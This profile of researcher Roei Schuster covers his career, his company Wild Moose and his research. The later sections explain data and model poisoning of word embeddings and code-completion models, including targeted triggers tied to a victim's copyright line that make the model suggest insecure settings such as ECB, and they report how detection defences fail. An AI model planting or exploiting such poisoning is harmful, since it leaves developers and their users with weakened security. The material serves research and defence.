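# Roei Schuster: career and research in computer security and machine learning

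## Who is Roei Schuster?

Roei Schuster is a computer security researcher and the chief technology officer of Wild Moose, a company he co-founded whose software investigates failures in other companies' online services. His research is mainly about two subjects. The first is leaks from computer systems, where an outsider learns something private from the sound a machine makes or from patterns in its network traffic. The second is the security of machine learning, mostly of programs that process language. The directory csauthors lists at least 26 of his papers from 2016 to 2025. The earlier papers are mostly about leaks and the later ones mostly about machine learning, though some are about leaks from machine-learning systems.

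### Some terms

A *side channel* is an unintended signal, such as timing, sound or traffic volume, that reveals information a system should hide. Eran Tromer, a security researcher who has written many papers with Schuster, gives examples on his home page, *Eran Tromer*: a computer's noises, its electric and electromagnetic emissions, programs competing for the same fast memory, and network traffic that identifies an encrypted video. Encryption scrambles a stream's content but leaves the size and timing of its packets visible. *Traffic analysis* is the attempt to work out the content from that size and timing.

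A *language model* is a program that has learned from text to assign probabilities to the next word or piece of a word. After "once upon a", it should give nearly all of the probability to "time". The *training corpus* is the text or code from which the model learns. Much of it can come from public places where strangers write, which makes *data poisoning* possible. In this attack, someone adds or alters items in the corpus so that the finished model behaves differently, without needing access to the model itself. In *model poisoning*, an attacker who has access to the model changes its learned parameters directly.

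### From the Technion to Toronto

Schuster studied at the Technion, the technical university in Haifa, and then served in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit. Both facts come from Schuster himself, in a first-person biography in a copy of the Y Combinator listing for the company *Wild Moose* and in an interview with the company's three founders, Tech on the Rocks' *From Art to Science*. He described much of the work in the unit as cybersecurity. He met Tom Tytunovich, later a co-founder of Wild Moose, on what he thinks was his first day there.

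Schuster's doctorate also began in cybersecurity. His first listed paper, written with Tromer in 2016, is about controlling how information moves inside an Android app. He later moved to New York to finish the degree at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in the city, and gradually turned to the security of AI, particularly language processing. He said on the podcast that he did so because human language seemed the most interesting thing he could spend a doctorate on. He added, with some regret, that the field has since solved its engineering problems without finding out how human language works.

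Sources disagree about which university awarded Schuster's doctorate. The widely used computer-science bibliography dblp, in its entry *Roei Schuster*, lists a 2021 thesis at Tel Aviv University titled *Data-Oriented Systems Security*. The Startup Intros directory entry *Roei Schuster* gives Cornell, and Schuster's own company, Wild Moose (2025), also described its technology chief as having a Ph.D. from Cornell. Schuster's biography in the Y Combinator listing names both universities.

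The bibliographic record contradicts the Cornell-only version and is better evidence, because it gives the title and year of a particular thesis, while the other sources give only a line of biography. The confusion is easy to explain, since the 2017 paper on video streams and the 2021 paper on code completion both list Schuster under Tel Aviv University and Cornell Tech. Most likely, his degree is from Tel Aviv and he did much of the research for it in New York. The thesis's title page would settle the matter, but the thesis does not seem to be openly available.

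Schuster then took a postdoctoral post at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. CleverHans, Nicolas Papernot's laboratory at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, lists Schuster as a postdoctoral fellow working on security and privacy, language processing and systems, but gives no dates. Schuster recalled talking seriously about a company from the beginning of the post and quitting after about half a year. But dblp lists a 2021 preprint that Schuster wrote with Papernot's group, and Yasmin Dunsky, the third founder, said the founders chose a business idea before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Together, these suggest that the post began around the end of 2021 and ended in 2022 or very early 2023. That is longer than half a year, unless Schuster was counting from the start of the talks or had written with the group before joining it.

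### Collaborators

Schuster worked on physical leaks with Tromer, who is now a professor at Boston University and was formerly at Tel Aviv University. Besides the Android paper, they wrote two papers with Daniel Genkin on signals that computers give off. The 2019 paper is about working out what a screen displays from the noise it makes, and the 2022 paper is about eavesdropping on PCs from a distance.

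Schuster's work with Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech began with traffic analysis, in the 2017 video paper that Tromer also co-wrote, and moved on to access control for internet-connected household devices. By 2020 the two were publishing on poisoned training text, and in 2024 they published on jamming *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) systems, which fetch relevant documents and give them to a language model along with the user's question. No other co-author in the dblp list has worked so evenly across both of Schuster's research lines.

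Schuster worked with Papernot's group on the privacy of machine learning. Several of these papers concern *federated learning*, in which many users' devices train a shared model by sending in updates while keeping their raw data. Franziska Boenisch, Adam Dziedzic and Ilia Shumailov, whom CleverHans also lists as members of the laboratory, are co-authors on that work. Schuster and Mor Geva have studied how language models store information. They wrote a 2021 paper on the subject with Jonathan Berant and Omer Levy, and a 2023 paper, with others, on how models recall memorised idioms.

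A few of Schuster's projects don't fit neatly into either line of research. In 2023 Schuster published a paper on perceptual hashing with the cryptographer Matthew Green, Tromer and four others. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image that stays roughly the same when the image is resized or recompressed, so a service can use it to check uploads against a list of known images. The team attacked these fingerprints with adversarial machine learning, which computes small changes to an input that make a program misjudge it. The work first appeared in 2021, with "evaluating" in its title instead of "attacking". Schuster also worked with Tal Schuster, Darsh Shah and Regina Barzilay on why writing style is a poor way to detect machine-written fake news. In a 2022 study, Schuster, Tamir Mendel, Tromer and Eran Toch tried to predict when to offer older adults help with phone safety.

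### Wild Moose

Dunsky is the company's chief executive, Schuster its chief technology officer and Tytunovich its vice president for research and development. Dunsky had founded QueenB, an organisation that encourages women to enter the technology industry. She hardly knew the other two when the talks began, so the three rented a house in California and lived together for three months to test the idea and each other. Schuster planned to leave the postdoctoral position only if the three months went well.

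They settled on debugging, the work of finding out why software has failed. Around 2019 or 2020, Schuster had seen demonstrations of code completion built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had concluded that writing code was about to change a great deal. Debugging looked like a different problem, because finding the cause of a failure is more like searching through a large amount of scattered evidence than generating text. A nearly correct draft of code is still useful to an engineer, but a nearly correct explanation of a failure can send the engineer the wrong way.

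Sources also differ slightly on when Wild Moose was founded. Startupim's directory entry, *Wild Moose*, gives 2022. The company itself gives 2023, as do the news reports CTech's *Y Combinator-backed Wild Moose raises $7 million Seed* and Ynetnews' *Wild Moose emerges from stealth with $7M to transform incident response*. Wild Moose was also in the Winter 2023 batch of Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains startups. 2023 is therefore much better supported, and the earlier date may reflect the months the founders spent choosing an idea.

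When an online service breaks, the evidence is usually spread across logs of individual events, metrics that track performance over time, traces that follow a request between components, and the record of recent code changes. Engineers call the job of keeping such services running *site reliability engineering*, or SRE. Wild Moose's *Built for environments too complex for black-box AI* describes a process in which an alert first activates triage agents, small programs that run checks and narrow down the likely cause. Depending on what they find, they start more specialised agents. The software then posts its ranked hypotheses and suggested next steps in Slack or Microsoft Teams. The company aims to give an answer in under a minute because, as Dunsky explained on the podcast, engineers who wait more than four or five minutes will start investigating on their own.

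SiliconANGLE's *Site reliability engineering startup Wild Moose launches with $7M in funding* (2025) dates the company's seed round to October 28, 2025. The venture fund iAngels led the round, and the other investors included Y Combinator, F2 Venture Capital, Maverick Ventures and Dropbox co-founder Arash Ferdowsi. CTech reported that the company had ten employees.

The performance figures all come from the company or its customers, and they vary. Wild Moose claimed that early customers, including Wix, Redis, GoFundMe and Lemonade, were cutting their average time to resolve an incident "by up to 80%". SiliconANGLE, covering the same day's news, reported the company's figure as up to 75%. Wild Moose's team page advertises a 40% reduction in investigation time at the outset and 85% precision in identifying issues. These measure different things, so they needn't contradict each other, but "up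 to" describes the best case and none of the figures has a published method. The volume of use is also uncertain, since in the same interview Schuster spoke of tens of thousands of alerts a month and Dunsky of hundreds of thousands.

By November 2026, Wild Moose was describing its product as a fleet of agents that helps prevent incidents as well as explain them (*From firefighting to fewer fires with agentic AI*). Dunsky had argued for that shift in September, writing for Wild Moose (2026) that tools which only react to failures can make reliability worse, because AI keeps changing and patching the system until nobody understands it. The market has also become crowded and expensive. Wild Moose's competitor Traversal raised $120 million that November at a valuation of $1 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Traversal raises 120 million for AI site reliability engineering* (2026), which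 is about seventeen times Wild Moose's seed funding.

### What Schuster has said in public

Most of Schuster's public remarks outside the research papers date from early 2026. Play Podcasts' *Tech on the Rocks* lists the founders' interview under March 17, and Wild Moose's blog index, *Overcoming Challenges in Site Reliability Engineering*, lists two posts under his name from the same month.

Schuster opens the more substantial post, Wild Moose's *Micro Agents* (2026), by calling the industry consensus on AI agents wrong, "or at least, wildly incomplete". He criticizes the use of autonomous agents, in which a language model picks an action, checks the result, and repeats until it marks the task as finished. Each repetition costs money and takes time. He argues that most investigations repeat earlier ones. An engineer who sees a jump in server errors checks the same dashboards and logs as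 last time, largely by habit. A *micro agent* encodes that routine as ordinary code with fixed steps, and calls a language model only where the results need interpretation.

The low cost also matters for testing. A compiler can show a programmer many kinds of mistake within seconds, but debugging has no such check. Schuster's substitute is to run the agent on a customer's past incidents and count how often it finds the cause that the engineers eventually found. He reasoned on Tech on the Rocks that if the agent succeeds on twenty old incidents, it will very likely find the cause of most of the next five.

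That inference holds only as far as future failures resemble old ones, which Schuster acknowledges is the premise of machine learning in general. It is weakest for a failure nobody has seen before. For those cases he would put an autonomous agent back in charge and let it use whole micro agents as its tools, so the disagreement with the rest of the industry is partly about the default. He also claims that micro agents, once tuned, beat autonomous ones on accuracy as well as cost. The benchmarks for that are in a whitepaper which the company offers on request. (Not all of the company's marketing has caught up with the argument: Wild Moose still tells visitors that it decided to make its agent "fully autonomous".)

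In the other post, Wild Moose's *We Should Just Build It Ourselves* (2026), Schuster warns engineering teams that they can build a convincing demo in a week and a prototype in a month, but will then spend six months learning that the language model was not the hard part. He sells the alternative, though he also says he hears this from teams every week.

He sounds less certain in the interview, where he said that nobody yet knows which kind of training will suit debugging best. Debugging might need the rigour of a model that is good at mathematics, or the broad knowledge of one that is good at code, and he was looking forward to training models to find out. He also conceded a drawback of his own approach, which is that software tuned tightly around one fast, cheap model is hard to move to a cleverer one. Asked for a favourite outage, he described a system with a memory leak that would hang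 for about twenty minutes before it crashed and a watchdog program restarted it. His fix was a small program named "watch cat" that crashed the system every ten minutes, which he said was no solution at all.

No talk, interview or post turned up in which Schuster takes a position on the wider risks of AI.

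## How did Schuster move from encrypted traffic to language models?

Schuster's early papers on leaks used machine learning to interpret signals. By 2020 he was studying leaks from machine-learning software itself. He had recognised videos from a series of sizes in 2017, and in 2020 he recognised pieces of writing in much the same way.

### Recognising a video from its traffic

In *Beauty and the Burst* (2017), Schuster, Shmatikov and Tromer traced a leak in encrypted video to MPEG-DASH, a streaming standard that many large services use. A service cuts each video into segments of about equal duration. Its encoder uses more bytes for scenes where a lot happens and fewer for still ones, so two five-second segments can differ greatly in size. The player first fills a buffer, then fetches one whole segment at a time, pausing until the buffer has room for the next. Anyone watching the connection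 sees bursts of packets separated by pauses, and the size of each burst closely follows the size of the segment, even when the stream is encrypted.

The team demonstrated this with a clip from the *Planet Earth* series in which an iguana escapes from snakes and then rests on high ground. They repeated 15 seconds of the resting iguana to make a calm scene of 45 seconds, did the same with the chase, and alternated the two scenes for half an hour. YouTube divided the video into five-second segments, so each scene filled nine of them. After about 50 seconds of buffering, the player fetched a segment every five seconds, and the bursts alternated between nine large ones and nine small ones. An ordinary film has a less regular pattern, which makes it easier to tell from other films.

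To find out how often such a pattern is unique, the team collected 3,558 YouTube videos and described each by the sizes of its segments and the differences between neighbouring segments. Two descriptions counted as matching if their total difference was under 3.5 million bytes, which left ample room for measurement error. If two videos differ by more than 7 million bytes, no measurement can match both. In the collection, 671 videos (about 19%) had a high enough bitrate and enough variation to count as distinctive, and each of these differed from every other video by more than 7 million bytes.

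That took more than two million comparisons, and the team used them to estimate that the chance that two videos collide is probably below two in a million. YouTube has billions of videos, so that chance still matters for a rarely watched one. But the test used only segment sizes and a crude rule, and a better detector could recognise more than 19%.

For the attack, the team trained a neural network, a program that learns to classify data from labelled examples. They played 100 Netflix titles 100 times each, recorded the first minute of traffic every time, and kept 30% of the recordings for testing. The network gave each answer a confidence score, so the attacker could discard doubtful ones. With a strict confidence threshold, the Netflix detector recognised 93% of the streams it should have (a recall of 0.93), with a false-positive rate of 0.0005. On YouTube, the team tested 18 chosen titles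 against a large group of other videos, and recall was 0.988 with no false positives.

False positives matter so much because any particular video is rare. If an observer is looking for one video among 100,000 that people watch, a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 other videos will raise about 100 false alarms for the one true match. This makes the YouTube result stronger than the Netflix one. The Netflix test contained only the 100 known titles, so it could not directly measure how often the detector would mistake an unfamiliar film for a known one. Schuster and colleagues argued that such mistakes would be uncommon, because the network did not consistently confuse any two titles.

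An attacker can identify a video without seeing its traffic, using a web advertisement that runs a small program in the browser. The browser stops that program from looking into other tabs, but lets it exchange data with its own server. In one experiment, the server sent the advertisement enough data to nearly fill the household's internet connection. Whenever another laptop in the home fetched a segment of video, the two streams competed for bandwidth and the advertisement's messages arrived late, so the delays followed the video's bursts of traffic. With ten Netflix titles and six minutes of measurement, the detector chose the right title 96.5% of the time. The team saw similar delays with a Roku, a device for streaming to a television, but did not report an accuracy for it.

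The attack has practical limits. A service stores each title in several versions for different screens and connection speeds. Each version has its own segment sizes, so the attacker must train a separate detector for each by playing the title many times. The team thought that hundreds or thousands of titles were feasible and that going further would take a lot of resources. They did not test the attack on a connection so poor that the player keeps switching versions. Other heavy traffic on the same connection could also obscure the pattern.

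Much of that expense turned out to be avoidable. A player has to know where each segment is before it can fetch it, so services provide index files from which anyone can work out the segment sizes. Andrew Reed and Michael Kranch had already used such information in 2017 to catalogue about 42,000 Netflix videos. Björklund and Duvignau (2025), in *Endangered Privacy*, went much further. In less than a day, and from one computer, they collected the segment sizes of 242,364 videos, covering the libraries of Amazon Prime Video, Max and the Swedish service SVT Play. Their system looks up live traffic in this database and needs no neural network. (Schuster and colleagues had also tried to build detectors straight from video files, but found this relatively ineffective.)

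Björklund and Duvignau tested the system on 900 ten-minute streams. It identified 898 and misidentified none. When viewers used a VPN, which sends all their traffic through one encrypted tunnel, it identified 835 of 840. An eavesdropper who could only pick up the Wi-Fi signal identified 719 of those 840, and nearly all the misses were Amazon streams from which the receiver had lost data. The test viewers had steady connections and were doing nothing else online, so busier households would probably be harder to monitor. Even so, the 2017 leak still existed eight years later and had become much easier to exploit.

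The leak is hard to fix. Padding every segment to the same size would waste a lot of bandwidth. Cutting the video into segments of equal size would leak information through timing instead, because the segments would differ in duration. Björklund and Duvignau suggest that the player let its buffer run down to a random level and then fetch a varying number of segments at once, but they have not tested how well this works.

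Genkin, Pattani and colleagues (2018) showed in *Synesthesia* that sound can also reveal what is on a screen. LCD screens make a faint, high-pitched noise that changes with the brightness of each row of pixels, probably because the changing demand for power makes parts of the power supply vibrate. Neural networks trained on recordings of this noise identified which of 97 websites was showing with 91% accuracy, using either a phone near the screen or a microphone in a parabolic dish about ten metres away. Reading text off the screen was harder, and the team tried it only with very large letters.

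### Recognising a text from the model that completes it

The video and screen papers used machine learning to attack ordinary video players and monitors. *De-Anonymizing Text by Fingerprinting Language Generation* (Sun, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2020) made the machine-learning software the target. It showed that when an autocomplete program runs a language model to suggest the next word as someone types, another program on the same computer can collect enough information from the model's activity to recognise the text later.

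The leak comes from *nucleus sampling*, a common way of choosing the next word from a language model's predictions. Always taking the most probable word makes text repetitive, and drawing from the model's whole vocabulary often produces gibberish. Nucleus sampling ranks the words by probability and draws only from the top ones, called the nucleus. It keeps as many words as it can without their total probability going over a limit, which was 0.9 in the experiments.

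Suppose the possible next words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.08 and 0.07. The first three add up to 0.85, and the fourth would bring the total to 0.93, so the nucleus has three words. After "once upon a", the model might give "time" a probability of 0.85 and the next candidate 0.06. Together they add up to 0.91, so the nucleus is just "time". At the start of a post, almost anything could come next. If the model gave 10,000 words a probability of 0.0001 each, the nucleus would have 9,000 words.

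The size of the nucleus therefore rises and falls along a text, much as segment sizes do along a video. Sun and colleagues treated the series of sizes as a fingerprint. They joined Reddit users' posts into long sequences, ran GPT-2 over them, and measured the straight-line distance between the resulting series, with one dimension for each word. For sequences of 2,700 words, the distances clustered around 105,000. Depending on the forum, the sizes varied enough for the method to work in 42% to 78% of sequences. The share was higher for forums with shorter posts, probably because the model's predictions are least certain at the start of a post.

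Another program can estimate the nucleus sizes through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. The widely used Hugging Face library removed the words outside the nucleus one at a time in a loop, so the number of repetitions was the size of the vocabulary minus the size of the nucleus. The spying program clears one instruction of that loop from the cache, waits, and times how long the instruction takes to load again. A quick load means the autocomplete program has just used it. The loop runs much faster than the spying program can check, so the spying program detects only about 1.1% of the repetitions, but that share is steady, so the attacker can scale the count back up.

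The attacker stores these measurements with an identifier for the computer, such as its internet address. When an anonymous text appears online, the attacker runs the same model over it, works out the nucleus sizes and looks for a stored measurement that is close enough. The attack can link a published text to a computer, but it does not reconstruct text the attacker has never seen.

The rule for "close enough" is a more careful version of the one in the video paper. The team estimated the smallest distance expected between two unrelated texts, subtracted the largest expected measurement error, and used the result as the cut-off, which was about 32,000 for 2,700 words. They tested the attack by running users' posts from the archived forum of Silk Road, an online black market, through an autocomplete program. Of 41 users who had written enough, 18 had series that varied enough, and the attack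 matched all 18 correctly. Those users' measurements were between about 21,000 and 26,000 from the right text. In a second test, on messages from Ubuntu chat rooms, the attack identified 185 of the 186 users whose measurements were usable.

The attack works, but under favourable conditions. The attacker needs a program already running on the victim's computer and, for reliable matches, roughly 2,000 words of text. The team also did not simulate the way people delete and rewrite as they type. The guarantee against false positives rests partly on extrapolation. The team fitted a curve to the distances they had measured and extended it to a probability of one in a billion billion, which is too small to check with any sample of texts.

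Unlike the video leak, this one takes little extra computation to fix. The team's replacement code goes through the whole vocabulary every time and does the same arithmetic for each word, so the number of repetitions no longer depends on the text. The loop became 15% slower on average, but it is such a small part of generating text that the slowdown was indistinguishable from normal variation in running time. The team sent the code to Hugging Face. Some leakage could remain, since the arithmetic can take slightly different times for different numbers, but an attacker would need far more precise measurements to use it.

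### Looking inside the model

The fingerprinting attack uses the model's numerical output and does not depend on how the model computes it. By then Schuster was also working on data poisoning, which naturally leads to the question of what a model stores from its training text. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied that question in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The paper is research on language processing more than on security, and it formed part of Mor Geva's doctorate.

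GPT-2 and most later language models are *transformers*. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier words, and the feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Feed-forward parts hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, but researchers had paid much more attention to the other third. Leaving out some minor terms, a feed-forward part computes:

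FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Here x is a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and K and V are tables of numbers the model has learned. Each row of K is a *key*. Multiplying x by a key gives a score for how well the text matches that key, and f changes negative scores to zero. Each key has a corresponding row in V, called its *value*. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its key's score. If three keys score 2, −1 and 0.5, the output is twice the first value plus half of the third.

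Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues had pointed out in 2019 that this is almost the same calculation as in a key-value memory, which retrieves stored items according to how well their keys match a query. Geva and colleagues wanted to know what the items are. They conjectured that a key detects a pattern in the text, and that its value holds a prediction of what usually comes next.

To test the part about keys, they took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and chose ten keys at random from each layer, 160 out of 65,536. For each key, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training corpus that gave it the highest scores. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns in at least three of the 25. They labelled a pattern "shallow" if it concerned wording, such as the same last word, and "semantic" if it concerned topic. They found at least one pattern for every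 key, and 3.6 on average.

In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow. One key in the first layer, for example, responded to text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one key responded to sentences about television shows that shared little wording. The team checked the difference on another 1,600 keys by deleting the last word of each example. This changed the scores less in the upper layers, as expected if those keys depend less on exact wording. The labelling is weaker evidence, since only one person labelled each key and the top 25 examples cannot show what a key does when it responds weakly.

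The evidence about values is weaker. The team converted each value into a ranking of possible next words, and checked whether the top word was the real next word in the key's best example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose quickly from layer 11, to as much as 3.5%. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but more than 96% of the values still failed the test. The test is strict, and some values fit the conjecture very well. One value's top word was "part", which was the real next word in 92% of its key's 50 best examples, including "owing in large part". The conversion may also not work in the lower layers, which could represent words differently.

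A single memory rarely determines the prediction. A typical text activated hundreds of memories in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any one memory. The model also carries a running prediction from layer to layer. The feed-forward layers usually did not change its top word, and when they did, the new word was usually a compromise that neither the running prediction nor the feed-forward layer had ranked first.

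Other researchers call a key's score the activation of a *neuron*, so the paper is relevant to a more recent argument about whether to study models neuron by neuron. Researchers have commonly thought that a single neuron responds to too many unrelated things to be a good unit of study, so they built tools such as *sparse autoencoders* and *transcoders*. These are extra networks that learn to represent a layer's computation using cleaner units, called features. The average of 3.6 patterns per key fits the common view fairly well.

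The latest results are more favourable to neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) revisited the key-value formula and reached the conclusion in its title. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a model's computation takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control behaviour on a grammar task. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders and found that many active features in late layers were close copies of single neurons. The remaining features varied more between training runs, but transcoders still recovered fine-grained concepts better than neurons did.

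These results support the 2020 decision to study a layer one key at a time. They support the conjecture about values less strongly, because a neuron can be a good unit of study without storing a prediction of the next word.

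## How can planted training text change what a language model does?

In 2020 Schuster and several colleagues described two attacks on the text from which language software learns. One changes what a program takes a word to mean, and the other changes the code that a programming assistant suggests. Both can work by data poisoning, so the harm comes only once someone trains on the planted text. (The blocker documents of Schuster's later work need no training, because they act when a user asks a question.)

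### Changing the meaning of a word

A *word embedding* is a list of numbers standing for a word, placed so that words with related meanings lie close together. Algorithms such as GloVe compute these lists from a large corpus, often Wikipedia or Twitter, by counting which words appear near which others. Nobody tells the algorithm what a word means, so anyone who can add text to the corpus can influence the answer. Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Humpty Dumpty*, worked out how to do this deliberately. (The second Schuster is Tal Schuster. The title comes from the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who insists that words mean whatever he chooses.)

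Embeddings reflect two kinds of closeness. Words have *first-order proximity* if they often appear together, like "polar" and "bear", and *second-order proximity* if they appear near the same other words, like "horrible" and "terrible". These two rarely appear side by side, since either makes the other redundant. In a GloVe embedding of Wikipedia, "terrible" was among the three nearest neighbours of "horrible", but it came 3,675th when the team ranked words only by how strongly they co-occur with "horrible". Planted text that only repeats two words together would therefore miss much of what GloVe measures.

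The basic quantity is a score for each pair of words, u and v:

score(u, v) = max(log C − b_u − b_v, 0)

C is the number of times the two words appear near each other, with closer appearances counting for more. The biases b_u and b_v are larger for common words, so appearing near "the" counts for little. The first few appearances may not raise the score at all, the next ones raise it a lot, and later ones raise it less and less. Suppose the biases add up to 2. If C is 7 or less, the score is zero. If C is 10, its natural logarithm is 2.30 and the score is 0.30. Raising C to 100 lifts the score to 2.61, but raising it by another 90 adds only 0.64.

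This score measures first-order proximity. To measure second-order proximity, the team listed each word's scores with the whole vocabulary in a row and compared the rows. Two words with identical rows count as very close even if they never appear together. GloVe gives the two kinds of proximity roughly equal weight, so the team rescaled the first-order score and averaged it with the second. An attacker can use this estimate to calculate which additions to the corpus should move a word furthest with the least text. The planted text consists of short word sequences, some that put the word next to its target and others that put it among the target's usual neighbours.

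The estimate is only moderately correlated with distances in a finished embedding (0.56 for GloVe), but the team could still use it to change those distances. They took 100 random pairs of fairly common words and tried to move one word of each pair closer to the other. The median word initially ranked 192,073rd among its partner's neighbours. After the team added at most 1,250 sequences per pair to Wikipedia, the median rank was 2. An attacker who had only a tenth of Wikipedia and guessed the wrong training settings also achieved a median rank of 2.

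Moving a word also affects any program that uses the embedding. Some search engines widen a query by adding each word's nearest neighbours, so a candidate could hide a made-up string in a résumé and plant training text that makes the string a neighbour of "iOS". The team tried this with 18 search terms and about 2,000 résumés. The made-up string became the nearest neighbour of 11 terms, with an average of 211 planted sequences. A more cautious setting succeeded for 17 terms, with an average of 661. When the attack worked and the engine added one neighbour per word, the résumé's median rank in searches for a full job title rose from 103rd to 6th.

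The second target was software that finds names in tweets and sorts them into categories such as companies, places and people. The better of two such programs recognised 12 of about 65 unfamiliar company names as companies. After the team moved the names' embeddings closer to those of places, it recognised only 6 as companies and labelled 19 as places, up from 4. The team also planted an invented company's name near the names of well-known companies, then gave its embedding to the real names. The program then recognised 25 of them, compared with 7 when they had no useful embedding. The program was weak to begin with, but its overall accuracy hardly changed, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect anything.

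In the translation test, the team made up English words and tried to make the software translate each one the same way as a real word. The software translated 82% of the real words correctly into Spanish, and the attack succeeded for 72% of those. The figures were 76% and 51% for German, and 69% and 58% for Italian. The team had poisoned only the English corpus, so the same planted text worked for all three languages.

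One defence is to discard sentences that look unnatural, since most of the planted sequences were ungrammatical. The team used GPT-2 to score how likely each sentence was. A filter that removed 80% of the planted sequences also removed only 20% of the genuine tweets, which might be acceptable. The team then built new sequences from runs of words that already occurred in the corpus. Removing 80% of those would have meant losing 70% of the genuine text. Even after filtering out half the corpus, the median made-up word was still its target's second-nearest neighbour. Building the sequences this way roughly doubled the number needed, from 41 to 81. Filtering probably failed because real tweets are often ungrammatical too.

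GloVe represents a word with the same numbers wherever it appears, while newer models compute different numbers for each context. The team did not attack the newer models, but they suspected that language models trained on public text had a similar weakness.

### Poisoning code completion

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues tested that suspicion on code completion, in which a language model suggests the next piece of a program as someone types. They tried to make the model suggest three insecure settings. The first was ECB, an encryption mode that handles each block of data separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption. The second was SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for protecting internet connections. The third was too few rounds of computation when turning a password into an encryption key, which makes the password easier to guess.

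In data poisoning, the attacker adds files to public code repositories. In model poisoning, the attacker trains the finished model further on such files. This requires much more access, such as control of an editor plug-in or of the server where a company trains its model.

An untargeted attack makes the model give the insecure suggestion to everyone, while a targeted attack limits it to a particular repository, developer or company. The target's files often share a distinctive line, such as a copyright notice. The attacker plants some files that combine this line with the insecure setting and others that omit the line and use a secure setting, so the model learns to make the insecure suggestion only when the line is present. The attacker doesn't need to change the victim's code, because it already contains the line.

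Planted text can change a model's suggestions for one chosen project, such as NetEase, an open-source tool for downloading music. NetEase encrypts its requests, and each of its files begins with a comment containing the repository's name. Where the programmer has to choose an encryption mode, the clean GPT-2 model gave the more secure CBC mode a probability of 92.9% and ECB 3.8%. After targeted model poisoning, it gave ECB 100%. In four files from other repositories, average confidence in ECB fell from 5.6% to zero, so suggestions there became slightly safer. The model's general accuracy, measured by how often the programmer's actual choice was among its top five suggestions, fell from 92.6% to 91.1%.

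The team then inserted such choices into a much larger set of files and counted how often the insecure setting was the top suggestion. They also tested Pythia, an older kind of model that Microsoft had used for code completion. Before the attacks, the insecure setting was the top suggestion in under 4% of cases. The table gives the rates after the attacks, with the rates for files outside the targeted repositories in brackets.

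| Model and insecure setting | Untargeted, model poisoning | Untargeted, data poisoning | Targeted, model poisoning | Targeted, data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 100% | 100% | 73.6% (0.3%) | 49.5% (22.0%) |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 93.0% | 90.5% | 69.6% (0.8%) | 46.3% (25.0%) |
| GPT-2, too few rounds | 100% | 77.4% | 71.5% (0.1%) | 37.7% (25.4%) |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.1% | 0.0% | 27.3% (0.8%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
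| Pythia, SSLv3 | 92.7% | 39.5% | 58.2% (3.3%) | 96.7% (11.7%) |

For untargeted attacks on GPT-2, planting files (data poisoning) worked nearly as well as retraining the model, except for the password setting. In targeted attacks, data poisoning alone also led GPT-2 to make the insecure suggestion in 22% to 25% of files outside the target, so the precision of the NetEase attack depended on access to the model. The figures for targeted data poisoning are also less certain, because each comes from only three repositories. Data poisoning did not reduce the model's general accuracy, which is an advantage for the attacker.

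This attack takes more effort than the abstract's phrase "a few specially-crafted files" suggests. Most of the experiments used 800 to 2,400 files, and targeted data poisoning of GPT-2 used 6,000. Even 800 files came to about 180,000 lines of code, and only 1.5% of repositories were that large. An attacker could spread the files over several repositories, but that would still take a lot of work.

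The abstract also calls existing defences "largely ineffective", a description that fits some of them better than others. Two of the defences look for poisoned files by examining the numbers inside the model as it reads each file. *Activation clustering* sorts the files into two groups and labels one of them as poisoned. *Spectral signatures* looks for files that stand out along the main direction in which the numbers vary. The team made the test easy by giving the defender some of the attacker's own files. Activation clustering still flagged 34% to 88% of the clean files, while catching 73% to 100% of the poisoned ones. Spectral signatures flagged 18% to 90% of the clean files and caught 39% to 100% of the poisoned ones. In its best case, it caught every poisoned file but also flagged nearly a fifth of the clean ones, which a developer would have had to discard.

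*Fine-pruning* is meant to repair the model instead. The defender removes the least active parts of its last layer and retrains the model on trusted code. This worked on GPT-2, where the insecure setting was then the top suggestion in at most 4% of cases. General accuracy fell by up to 2.3 percentage points. The team argued that this loss is too large for a product that competes on accuracy, but a company worried about security might well accept it. On Pythia, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by about 7 points and left SSLv3 as the top suggestion in a third or more of the affected files in three of the four attacks.

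### Do programmers accept the suggestions?

A poisoned suggestion does harm only if someone accepts it, and *You Autocomplete Me* did not test whether developers would. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 30 professional developers in three groups of ten. One group had a poisoned completion tool, another had a poisoned tool that wrote whole snippets from English descriptions, and the third had no AI tool. The developers did not know about the poisoning. One of their tasks was to encrypt social security numbers.

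Three of the ten developers with the completion tool accepted ECB, and so did eight of the ten with the snippet tool. Of the nine who finished the task without a tool, one chose ECB. Knowing about security does not seem to have helped, since all three who accepted ECB from the completion tool were among that group's four security specialists. The groups were small, and nobody reviewed the code as a company might before releasing it. Still, 2020-style completion was less dangerous than the snippet tool, and assistants have since moved towards writing more of the program at once.

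### Later evidence on larger models

The models of 2020 were much smaller than today's. The team's GPT-2 model took about 12 hours to train on one graphics card. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported evidence that larger models are not harder to poison, even though they learn from much more clean text.

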